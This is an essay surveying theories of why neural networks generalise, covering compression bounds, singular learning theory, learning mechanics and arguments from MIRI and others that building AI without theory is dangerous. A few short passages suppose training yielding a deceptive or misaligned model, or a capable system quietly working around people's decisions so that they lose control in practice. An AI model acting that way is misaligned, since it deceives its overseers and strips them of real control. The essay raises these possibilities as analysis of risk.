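| Model | Bound on next-token error | Part due to description length |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 47.50% | About 6 points |
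| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 47.85% | About 9 points |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 58.26% | About 20 points |
| Guessing | 99.99% | |

These guarantees apply to models that people have used, and Lotfi and colleagues showed with the smaller GPT2 that they reflect more than word frequencies. But the largest LLaMA2 model gets the weakest guarantee. Subtracting the last column from the one before suggests that it predicts the text slightly better than the others, but the bound's penalty for its extra parameters outweighs this advantage. The guarantees also cover only fresh draws of the next token after passages that occur in the data set, not new passages.

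Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded the loss itself for Pythia, a family of open language models. They used models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. For a typical case they put the training loss at about 2, meaning the model gives the actual next token a probability of around 13%. Their bound adds at most about 1.8 to the loss, which lowers the guaranteed probability to around 2%. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%, a loss of about 11. They argue that the gap between the training loss and the bounded loss should shrink as models grow, partly because rounding the parameters does less damage in a larger model. However, the largest term in the bound depends on the number of bits per parameter, and at a fixed four bits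 it did not shrink.

A more recent paper, *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), describes a way to encode a model by recording how it was trained instead of listing its parameters. An untrained student model generates candidate training texts, and a better-trained teacher picks the ones the student should learn from. The code records only the picks, which anyone with the same untrained student can replay to get the same trained model. Where student and teacher already agree, recording a pick takes almost no space, so the length of the code depends on how much the student has learned and hardly at all on its size. For models with the recommended ratio of data to parameters, the code came to about one bit per parameter. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters,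 and these do get tighter as the models grow.

Guarantees are easier to obtain for fine-tuning, because only the change to the model needs to be described, as long as the pretrained model didn't depend on the fine-tuning examples. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program does the scoring. They limited the change to very few adjustable numbers, which made it on average 14,796 times more compressible than ordinary fine-tuning and still kept 84–97% of the performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and above that of the model before fine-tuning.

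### Where the preference might come from

The bounds give stronger guarantees for compressible networks but don't explain why training should produce them. One answer is that more parameter settings compute a given simple function than a given complex one. Suppose a parameter setting is a long string of bits, and a network computes some function whenever k particular bits have the right values, regardless of the others. Then at least one in every 2^k settings computes that function. A function that needs 100 bits fixed is 2^900 times as common as one that needs 1,000.

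"Guess and check" chooses a network by drawing settings at random until one fits all n training examples. A function whose true error is above ε fits them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Once this bound is well below 2^(−k), nearly all the settings that fit produce functions with an error below ε. The error is then at most about k ln 2 / n, or 2.2% for k = 32,000 bits and n = 1 million examples. The procedure itself has no preference for simplicity, and it tends to choose simple functions only because more settings produce them.

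Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, credit Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) with early evidence that, in real networks, parameters drawn evenly at random produce some functions far more often than others. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* describes work showing that the favoured functions are the simple ones. Mingard and colleagues (2021) then analysed gradient descent as a kind of Bayesian sampling, in which a function's chances depend on how common it is among random networks and how well it fits the data. Singular learning theory mathematically develops the same idea, that the volume of parameter space producing a function affects its chances.

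If volume alone explained generalisation, guess and check would generalise as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues found that it generalised roughly as well, and Wilson relies on their result when he says that the biases of gradient descent help but aren't necessary. Peleg and Hein later found confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, because extra width helped only gradient descent.

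*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a case that can be settled by proof. The networks are products of matrices, and the task is to reconstruct a hidden table of numbers with a simple structure from a limited set of measurements. The paper proves that for certain networks, as width grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing parameters at random and ignoring the data. Each entry in a very wide random product is a sum of so many independent terms that the entries become practically unrelated, so measuring some of them gives no information about the rest. In networks without a nonlinear step, guess and check instead approaches perfect generalisation as depth grows. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

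Madhow and Wang proved a more favourable result for networks built from ReLUs, standard units that output zero for negative inputs. They assumed that some small network, of width w, explains the data. A larger network of width W and depth D can contain the small one in a vast number of ways, because most of its other weights hardly matter. The error of a random network that fits the data is then at most proportional to about wWD/n, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the depth of the small network. For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, wWD is 100,000, while the full network has about ten million parameters. The bound still gets worse as the network gets wider, which is consistent with what Peleg and Hein saw. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound rises to roughly that share times the width, which is vacuous for 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000.

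Volume therefore seems to explain part of the preference for simple solutions, but the claim that gradient descent is unnecessary looks too strong for wide networks, which include large modern ones.

### Does simplicity predict what a network will learn?

We can calculate the penalised polynomial's fitted curve from the data and the penalty, but we have to train a deep network before we can measure how far it compresses. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* objects that a generalisation bound is a theorem and makes no prediction that an experiment could refute. The post, which reviews about seven years of work since 2015, also says that no one can accurately predict a network's test performance from its design, parameters and training loss, or formally state the inductive bias that makes networks work.

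Compression provides evidence that a network has found a simple function, separate from the fact that it generalises. Without separate evidence, saying "It generalised because it found a simple function" would indeed be empty. Successful networks might also have turned out to be incompressible. Lotfi and colleagues trained small language models on sequences of numbers, some generated by short formulas and some random. As they compressed the models more severely, the models lost the random sequences much sooner than the patterned ones. The code that Qiu and colleagues developed also predicts that a model will gradually overfit when it is trained repeatedly on the same data.

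These predictions are about amounts, such as how large the gap can be or how fast it grows, and don't identify which function the network has learned. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed size get the same bound, even if one recognises dogs by their muzzles and the other by their collars. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low", and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks tend more strongly towards compressible solutions.

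The meaning of "simple" also changes during the argument. It means low powers for the polynomial, small weights for the linear model, and a short description for the bound. These meanings can conflict, since the function x^150 takes only five characters to write down but the polynomial's penalty nearly rules it out. Wilson uses flatness to explain why large networks prefer simple solutions, but he acknowledges that rewriting the same function with different parameters can change its flatness.

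Wilson's most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. Nobody can compute it, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. The measure depends on the programming language, though only up to the length of a program that translates one language into another. Wilson puts this at a few kilobytes and considers it negligible beside terabytes of data. He's right when the aim is a bound on a large model, but a few kilobytes could change a prediction about which of two functions a network will prefer, since the whole model in the worked example took only four. Such a prediction would need a language in which the functions favoured by a particular network and training method are short, and nobody has specified one.

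### Outside the training data

All these bounds assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. For cases from elsewhere, a preference for simplicity suggests that a model will continue the simplest pattern it found. A polynomial fitted to points on a line, for example, will stay roughly straight for some distance beyond them. Wilson gives a more impressive example, in which a network that estimates the angle of a face accurately predicts a 60-degree rotation after training only on angles far from 60 degrees. He credits the features that the network had learned, but the bound does not show when such features will suit new cases.

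A preference for simple solutions can also work against the developer. Suppose that every cat in a set of training photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors. A rule based on furniture might well be shorter than one based on ears and muzzles. A network that learned the furniture rule would get an excellent bound, because it would have a short description and no training errors, but it would misclassify every cat photographed in a garden. Arguments about whether training would produce a deceptive system also compare the lengths of rules, but those rules are far harder to write down.

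To get a guarantee back after a shift, Zhu and colleagues need labelled examples from the new source that played no part in choosing the model. The description-length term then drops out of their bound, leaving only Hoeffding's margin, as for any held-out test. They leave environments that change between training and use to future work.

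## The view that a predictive theory is being built

Some theorists accept that networks tend to learn simple solutions but want to calculate how training produces this tendency. Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", after mechanics, the branch of physics that describes how forces move objects. In the analogy, the parameters are the objects, and the slope of the loss is the force that moves them during training.

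Learning mechanics aims to predict the average case. An average-case theory would predict the generalisation gap for a typical training run, so an experiment could show it to be wrong, whereas a generalisation bound stays true even when the real gap is far smaller than the bound. For the CIFAR10 network in the random-label experiment, the theory would have to predict a gap near the real 14 points, and an upper limit of 90 would not be enough. However, it would give no guarantee about any single network.

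Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that a predictive theory is emerging. Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly, and they have learned from studying hypothetical networks of infinite size. A few simple empirical laws describe training. Theory can guide the choice of some settings that engineers used to find by trial and error. Networks trained in different ways are also alike in many respects.

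### Networks simple enough to solve

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear steps in between. It can represent only linear functions, but its training is still complicated because the parameters multiply each other.

The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and outputs abx. Suppose the correct multiplier is s, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and a and b start out equal and very small. If training moves in tiny steps, the product p = ab changes at the rate

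dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

p grows exponentially at rate 2s while it is small, then levels off at s. A pattern of strength 4 therefore takes roughly a quarter as long to learn as a pattern of strength 1. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with suitable data and starting values, a large linear network splits into separate components that each follow such an equation. The network learns the strongest patterns first, so if the noise lies mostly in the weak ones, it learns the signal before the noise.

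This provides a detailed mechanism for a simplicity bias, which the compression bounds did not. The mechanism holds exactly only for linear networks, but Simon and colleagues cite several experiments in which ordinary networks also learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

### Infinitely wide networks

Physicists derive the gas laws by treating a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules. Deep learning theorists similarly treat a layer as if it had infinitely many neurons, the units that each compute one intermediate number, but the result depends on how they scale the network as the number of neurons grows.

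Suppose a network adds up the contributions of N neurons, and training has to change the total by 1. The designer must shrink the sum somehow, or it would explode as N grows:

- If the designer divides the sum by √N and every neuron shifts its contribution by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by Nδ/√N = √N × δ. With 10,000 neurons, each has to shift by only 0.01. With infinitely many, the output changes although no neuron does.
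- If the designer divides by N, the output changes by δ, so each neuron has to shift by 1 however many there are.

Dividing by √N leads to the neural tangent kernel limit, which Jacot and colleagues described in 2018. The network's features, meaning the quantities its neurons compute from an input, stay as the random starting values left them. Training only changes how the network combines them. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input x′ changes the output at another input x:

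K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how sensitive the output at x is to each parameter. Because K stays fixed, training is a kind of linear regression. Theorists can calculate the final function and its expected error on new data without training a network, and the results agree well with experiments on networks of this type. But ordinary networks do change their features during training, and they often need much less data than the kernel theory predicts.

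Dividing by N leads to the mean-field limit, which several groups worked out around 2018. This limit describes the neurons as a population, and they come to specialise in patterns in the data. Real networks of modest size can show either behaviour. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the output was multiplied by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When it was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons.

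The fixed-feature theory may still be useful for understanding how language models are fine-tuned. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning comes close to the fixed-feature regime. If so, fine-tuning mostly recombines features from pretraining, and its effects might be easier to calculate than those of pretraining.

### Choosing a learning rate on a small model

If the learning rate is too low, training wastes computing power, and if it is too high, training fails. Engineers can try many values on a small model but not on one that costs millions to train. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, lets them find a good value on a small model and use it on the large one.

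Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. In a neuron that sums n inputs, each of size about 1, these moves are all in the direction that helps with the current example, so they add up and change the neuron's total by about nη. With η = 0.001, the total changes by 1 for a neuron with 1,000 inputs and by 10 for one with 10,000, which could wreck the training. μP divides the learning rate of such a layer by its width, so the change stays the same as the layer gets wider.

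The method's general formula for the learning rate is η = η₀ × width^c. The exponent c for each type of layer comes from theory, and engineers find η₀ by experiment. Yang and Hu proved that, for any choice of exponents under which training neither stalls nor explodes, an infinitely wide network either keeps its features fixed or learns them. μP is the choice that lets features change.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. With the usual scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider, but with μP it stayed nearly constant. The proof concerns infinite width, and theorists only partly understand why the best settings stabilise at widths far below the number of training examples.

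### The edge of stability

The one-parameter model that learned to multiply by 3 had the loss (2w − 6)² and a learning rate of 0.05. Each step multiplied the distance between w and 3 by 0.6. For any loss shaped like a parabola, this factor is 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Here S is 8, so the factor is 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6.

If S is larger than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and w overshoots further with every step. With a learning rate of 0.3, each step would multiply the model's distance from the answer by −1.4, so the model would never settle.

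The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR10, using the whole training set for every update. They found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there while the loss kept falling. One might have expected successful training to keep the sharpness well below that value. At a learning rate of 0.01 the plateau is near 200, and halving the learning rate doubles it.

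Damian and colleagues later explained why training doesn't diverge when the sharpness passes 2/η. The parameters start to bounce between the walls of a steep valley. Because the valley isn't a perfect parabola, the bouncing also pushes them along it to a stretch where the walls are less steep. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues approximated this jagged path with a smooth one that includes a penalty on curvature, and the smooth path closely matched the training of realistic networks.

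These predictions about real networks are precise, but the most complete results apply when each update uses all the data. Developers train large models on small random batches. Nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues also list as open questions how curvature affects the features a network learns and why limiting curvature sometimes improves generalisation.

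### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's test loss to the resources that went into it. For computing power C, the simplest version is

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

The constants C₀ and α come from fitting the formula to small training runs. Similar formulas hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million. On a graph with logarithmic axes the law is a straight line, which developers can extend to estimate a model's loss before training it. They also use such laws to divide a budget between a larger model and more data.

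Nobody can reliably calculate the exponent α in advance for realistic models. Simon and colleagues cite explanations based on the geometry of the data and on the mix of common and rare skills a task requires, but α may also depend on the network design and the training method. They regard predicting α as a decisive test for any theory of scaling. Until a theory passes that test, developers have no principled way to tell how far they can extrapolate the scaling law.

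Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave most of a model's behaviour unpredicted, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in a million, and the model's probability for the correct token falls from 90% to 1%. The loss on that token rises by ln 90, or 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000045. No one would notice this on a scaling curve, even if that token determined whether the model followed a dangerous instruction.

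Small improvements can also combine into large changes. If a task takes 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37%. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk, describes the practical result: more resources reliably improve overall performance, but their effect on any particular capability is much harder to predict.

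### Few practical successes

*Quick Paper Review* is a LessWrong post about Simon and colleagues' paper. The reviewer, who also wrote the earlier posts on the papers that "killed" deep learning theory, found a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics has mostly explained effects that were already known, with μP the main exception, and engineers could have found μP's rules by experiment or with a much simpler model. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

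The reviewer also objected that the field had lowered its ambitions. Learning mechanics is not meant to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They want a theory that leaves out most detail, and they expect it to help with safety partly by putting interpretability on firmer foundations.

In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer withdrew part of the criticism. The reviewer had seen μP as the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but older papers showed that it grew out of work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks. The field therefore had at least one tradition in which results built on each other and experiments confirmed the predictions. But the reviewer still saw no established explanation of why gradient descent finds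 solutions that generalise, or of which features a network will learn.

A commenter who had read about μP could not see how it would lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps a network's internal signals at a reasonable size. The reviewer agreed, and cited μP only to rebut the claim that theory never achieves anything. That limited use seems right, because μP is good evidence that mathematics can predict how large networks train, but gives almost no support to the idea that mathematics can predict how they will behave.

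### Singular learning theory

Another commenter asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why training generalises. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory, which describes an idealised Bayesian learner. The learner gives every parameter setting a probability that depends on how well the setting fits the data, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. It does not follow the slope of the loss, as gradient descent does.

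A region of good settings, or basin, can win a large share of the probability by fitting well or by being roomy. The learning coefficient, λ, measures the room. It describes how the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the tolerance ε gets stricter:

volume of settings within ε of the basin's lowest loss ∝ ε^λ

If the loss rises like a parabola in all d directions, λ is d/2. Each parameter that doesn't affect the loss lowers λ by 1/2, so a network with a billion parameters can have a λ far below half a billion.

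With n training examples, the data can tell apart settings whose average losses differ by more than about 1/n. The volume of settings that remain in play is therefore proportional to n^(−λ). The fit to the data contributes a factor of e^(−nL), where L is the lowest loss in the basin. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The basin with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. The first term grows much faster than the second, so fit matters more as the data increase.

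Suppose one basin is simpler than another, with a λ lower by 10, but its loss is higher by 0.01. With n examples, its free energy minus the other's is 0.01n − 10 log n. At 1,000 examples this is 10 − 69 = −59, so the simpler basin is overwhelmingly favoured. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. The change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. At 8,000 examples the simpler basin is still about 19,000 times as probable, and at 10,000 the more complex one is about 2,700 times as probable. More data of the same kind can therefore replace one solution with another, which might behave differently in new situations.

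The theory describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks with gradient descent. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* presents the Bayesian learner as a stand-in for networks trained that way, so researchers have to check the learner's predictions on real ones. Earlier experiments with "guess and check" showed that the two methods can differ, at least in wide networks.

Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about how much the theory explains. One defender said it shows why very large models need not generalise badly, but conceded that it does not explain why they generalise well. The same commenter expected the Bayesian probabilities to determine much of what gradient descent does. Another pointed out that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not that those solutions are good.

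The defender and a critic also disagreed about the formula itself, which leaves out terms that matter less as n grows. The defender argued that such approximations are common and highly successful in applied mathematics, and that only experiments can show when they are valid. The critic replied that theoretical reasoning could show this too, and guessed that large networks already generalise at amounts of data where the omitted terms are still larger than the ones the formula keeps. In the worked example, if the omitted terms differed by 20 between the two basins, the switch would move by more than 2,000 examples.

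### Two theories of generalisation from 2026

Two recent papers address the question directly for networks that learn features. Litman and Guo's *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) starts from the errors a network makes on its training examples. Those errors can form many patterns across the examples. For some patterns, the examples' pulls on each parameter cancel out, so training cannot reduce them. Litman and Guo call these patterns the reservoir and the rest the signal channel. They prove that error in the reservoir has no effect on any test output, because test outputs change only when parameters change, and these patterns of error move no parameters.

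By itself, this covers only errors that remain after training. A network that has fitted every wrong label exactly has no such errors, so something else must keep the noise it has absorbed from harming its predictions on new data. Litman and Guo's next theorem concerns training on small random batches. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. The random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the effect of the pattern has grown 10,000-fold and the effect of the random differences 100-fold.

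However, networks usually see the same examples many times, so the noise in those examples also keeps pushing the network in the same direction. Litman and Guo show that this effect is weak when there are many examples, provided that swapping examples hardly changes the updates. Their result depends heavily on this condition, since a network that meets it cannot be memorising much.

They also prove that, for squared-error loss, the changes in a network's test outputs are an exact linear function of the changes in its training outputs, even if the features change a great deal. In an experiment where the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps. Language models generally use a different loss, for which the theory leaves a remainder.

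Unusually, none of this requires the test cases to resemble the training data, whereas the results about expected error on new data require independent samples from one source. But the linear function comes from the record of the training run, so it can account for a network only after it has been trained. It also doesn't show whether the network's outputs are correct.

The theory also led to a new training rule, which changes a parameter only if the changes computed from each example in a batch are consistent enough in direction. On a small arithmetic task that networks tend to memorise long before they generalise, a network trained with the rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard method. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on human preferences, 30% of which they had reversed. The rule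 raised the model's accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound for fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some simplifications, it is

gap ≤ √( (1/n) × Σ over layers of (width in + width out) × d_eff )

Here d_eff is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions that the features entering a layer use. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. If its input features use 12 directions, which is typical of the later layers in Li and Xu's widest network, the layer adds only about 98,000 to the sum.

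Their total measure of complexity fell as networks grew. On MNIST it fell from 64 million to 48 million while the number of parameters rose from 6 million to 115 million. The gap hardly changed, at about 2 points for both networks, so image networks of increasing depth on CIFAR10 provide better evidence. As depth increased, the measure fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million and the gap from 7.5 points to 5.8, although the second-shallowest network went against the trend. These networks are not fully connected, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

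The bound is still vacuous as a guarantee in these experiments. With 60,000 MNIST images, the square root of 48 million / 60,000 is about 28, or 2,800 percentage points, before any constants. The unconditional version of the theorem also depends on the unknown source of the data. Calculating the bound from the training examples alone requires a further condition on the features, and Li and Xu leave open when this condition holds.

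The two papers explain generalisation with different quantities, all of which can be calculated only after a network has been trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length survey of the field, describes deep learning theory as "a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs", which fits these two papers well.

### The case for a theory of data

Some researchers think theorists have been studying the wrong thing, because what a network learns depends mainly on its data. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* supports this view by noting that the same network design trained on different data produces completely different models, while different designs trained on the same data often develop similar features. Simon and colleagues give the example of image generators, which turn random noise into pictures. Generators with quite different designs produced almost identical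 pictures from the same noise.

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* went further, arguing that theories of the learning process have become sophisticated but still explain little about the most advanced language models, so the missing explanation probably lies in the data. A theory of data would have to measure, for example, how similar two tasks are. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive that from first principles, given only a way of scoring each task. Such a method would matter directly for safety, because developers who fine-tune a model on some tasks need to know which others will be affected.

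The reviewer was unconvinced, because theory in 2016 was also sophisticated and failed, and no one took that failure as evidence about data. Generalisation must also depend on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. The reviewer also asked why an adequate explanation should exist at all.

The similarity between designs is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers compare designs they already know work well. It suggests that the choice among good designs matters little, but most possible designs could still be useless. How similar two networks' features appear also depends on the measure of similarity. Simon and colleagues want theories of both data and learning, and they count the structure of natural data among the field's open problems. The practical argument for starting with data is better than the theoretical one. As the talk points out, developers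 mostly shape a model's values by changing what they train it on.

### Whether a theory could arrive in time

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve within the next decade. These include predicting the exponents of scaling laws, finding out whether networks minimise some precise measure of complexity, and defining what a feature is. A theory that predicted when a model would behave dangerously would probably need answers to several of these problems, and would then have to connect those answers to the model's behaviour.

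Some critics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent, that experiments are now cheap and that many more people are working on the problem. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. That timescale is a good reason not to give up, but also to doubt that the theory will be ready for the next few generations of models. Their more practical hope is for "local theories" of parts of the process, such as μP, which can be useful long before anyone explains a whole language model. So far, these have mainly made training cheaper and more reliable, which helps developers build powerful systems sooner.

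Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that AI is unlikely to solve the problem suddenly and on its own, and that human oversight will need a theory people can follow. The reviewer found this the weakest of their replies, mainly because of doubts about how useful current theory is.

Simon and colleagues offer little evidence for their prediction that human experts will remain involved. If AI systems took over much of the mathematics, the estimate of a decade could be far too long. They might help less with deciding which quantities a theory should describe, which is where the field seems most stuck. The point about oversight holds whether humans or AI systems develop the theory first. People who rely on a theory written by an AI system would need some way to check it, and for learning mechanics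 they could train new networks and compare the results with the theory's predictions.

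## The view that building without a theory is a central danger

If a theory of deep learning is a decade or more away, developers will build several more generations of models without one. Some researchers think this is a central danger of AI. *MIRI's Approach*, an early statement of this view from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes a large part of the risk from superhuman machines to people building systems they don't fully understand. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, 2025).

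Ignorance alone doesn't make a technology dangerous, so the argument needs more steps. Its proponents word it differently, but their versions come to roughly this:

1. Training constrains a network's behaviour only on the cases it covers.
2. Many different networks behave alike on those cases and differently elsewhere.
3. Nobody can say in advance which of these networks training will produce.
4. Nobody can safely rehearse the situations in which a powerful system could do the most harm.
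5. Therefore, justified confidence in a powerful system requires a theory of how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since overparameterised networks can give the same answers on every photograph and still give different answers on cartoons. The claim that nobody can say which network training will produce is only partly true. Image generators with different designs produced almost identical pictures, so training may lead to a much narrower range of solutions than the number of possible ones suggests. Developers also know from experience roughly how a fine-tuned assistant will handle an ordinary new request, but they can't tell how far beyond such requests that experience applies.

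### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the best-known version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their thesis is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". The book's online supplement, in *Resources for Chapter 2*, explains that AI systems are code running on computers but differ from handcrafted software. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line that somebody wrote, but nobody wrote the parameters on which a neural network's behaviour depends. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, makes a similar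 comparison with a gardener, who can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. The supplement's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that researchers at the leading AI companies who study how these models work internally flatly denied this claim.

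Gardeners can grow tomatoes without a theory of how plants grow, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need to explain why AI developers can't learn by trial and error. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI with submarines. Early submarines often flooded or exploded, and engineers learned from the losses. A mature field of AI would have safety manuals and a thorough account of the pressures on an artificial mind as it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humanity can't risk the failures that engineering fields usually go through before they mature.

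Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* uses the history of neural networks to illustrate the kind of knowledge he thinks is missing. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, units with a smooth S-shaped response that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually discovered and adopted ReLUs, which are far simpler and work much better. Yudkowsky suspects that simple, robust solutions exist for controlling AI too, but without a "Textbook From The Future" that describes them, people will have to rely on the equivalent of sigmoids the first time a mistake could be fatal. He doesn't claim that any of the difficulties would defeat researchers who had a century to work on them.

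The example also shows that the textbook could be useful without much theory. Researchers adopted ReLUs because they worked, and equally reliable recipes for safety might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case for needing mature knowledge of some kind than for needing a mathematical theory.

### From data to structure to behaviour

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how developers try to make models behave well. Fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning from human preferences both change the data a model learns from. The data shape the structures that form inside the model, which determine what it does in new situations. Developers choose the data and observe some of the behaviour, but they understand little about how one leads to the other.

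Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemistry. A chemical engineer controls the ingredients and conditions to get a product with known properties. AI developers can use scaling laws to aim for a particular test loss with similar precision, but many different models could have that loss, and developers don't know beforehand what theirs will be able to do.

Better data might not solve the problem. Suppose developers write thousands of pages of rules and examples, and only a model with the intended behaviour can reach the lowest possible loss on them. Training could still produce a model following a simpler rule that works on most of the examples. Singular learning theory shows how this could happen in an idealised learner. If the simpler of the two basins in the earlier example were the misaligned solution, a developer who stopped at 8,000 training examples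 would almost certainly get it.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small networks built like language models learned to fit linear relationships to examples in their input. As the theory would suggest, training first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one. However, the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised. The experiment supports the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but not the worry that the simpler solution will be the bad one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base that worry on the argument that human values contain so many exceptions and subtle distinctions that a crude substitute will usually be simpler.

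Proponents of this view also worry about real patterns in the data. A highly capable system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions and start to work around them without openly contradicting them. People would then keep their formal authority but lose control in practice. Reinforcement learning adds a further complication because the model's actions help determine which data it learns from next.

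They want researchers to learn both to "read" the structures inside a model and to "write" them by designing patterns in the data. They admit that the level of understanding safety requires may be unattainable. The argument would still hold in that case, since a theory can be necessary even if nobody can develop it, but it would support not building the systems rather than doing more research.

### Seeing the cliff in advance

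In an interview with Will Petillo, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who has worked with MIRI's support, argues that nobody can reliably extrapolate from experiments without an underlying theory. A measured trend may continue until a system crosses some threshold and starts to behave quite differently, and the earlier measurements may not show where that threshold is. Researchers can keep updating their predictions, but she compares this to looking one step ahead when the cliff is three steps away.

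Kosoy contrasts AI with climate change. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can forecast conditions that nobody has observed, although with wide margins of error. Without the physics, they would have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and people could argue endlessly about whether one caused the other. She thinks the debate about AI is in this state, and that a theory could settle it either way, possibly by showing there is nothing to worry about.

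Kosoy's own research is about agents, which she defines as systems that have goals, learn sophisticated models of the world and use them to make long-term plans. She wants a mathematical definition of an agent that is aligned with human values, and algorithms that provably meet it. She would accept strong conjectures in place of proofs, as cryptographers do. She sees three ways this work could make real systems safer. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or replace deep learning with algorithms they understand. Failing that, they could prove results about simple algorithms and design practical systems by analogy.

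Kosoy argues that researchers can do this work without waiting for experiments, because algorithms are mathematical objects. The argument is weaker for trained networks, because their behaviour also depends on the data, and Kosoy says nobody has described mathematically what makes real-world data learnable.

Kosoy's plan also needs time. In the interview she expected AI that could threaten humanity's existence to take several decades to build. Others at MIRI expected it much sooner and had turned from mathematics to influencing policy. Kosoy replied that regulation can only delay such AI, and that someone must use the delay to develop the theory.

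### How much theory is enough?

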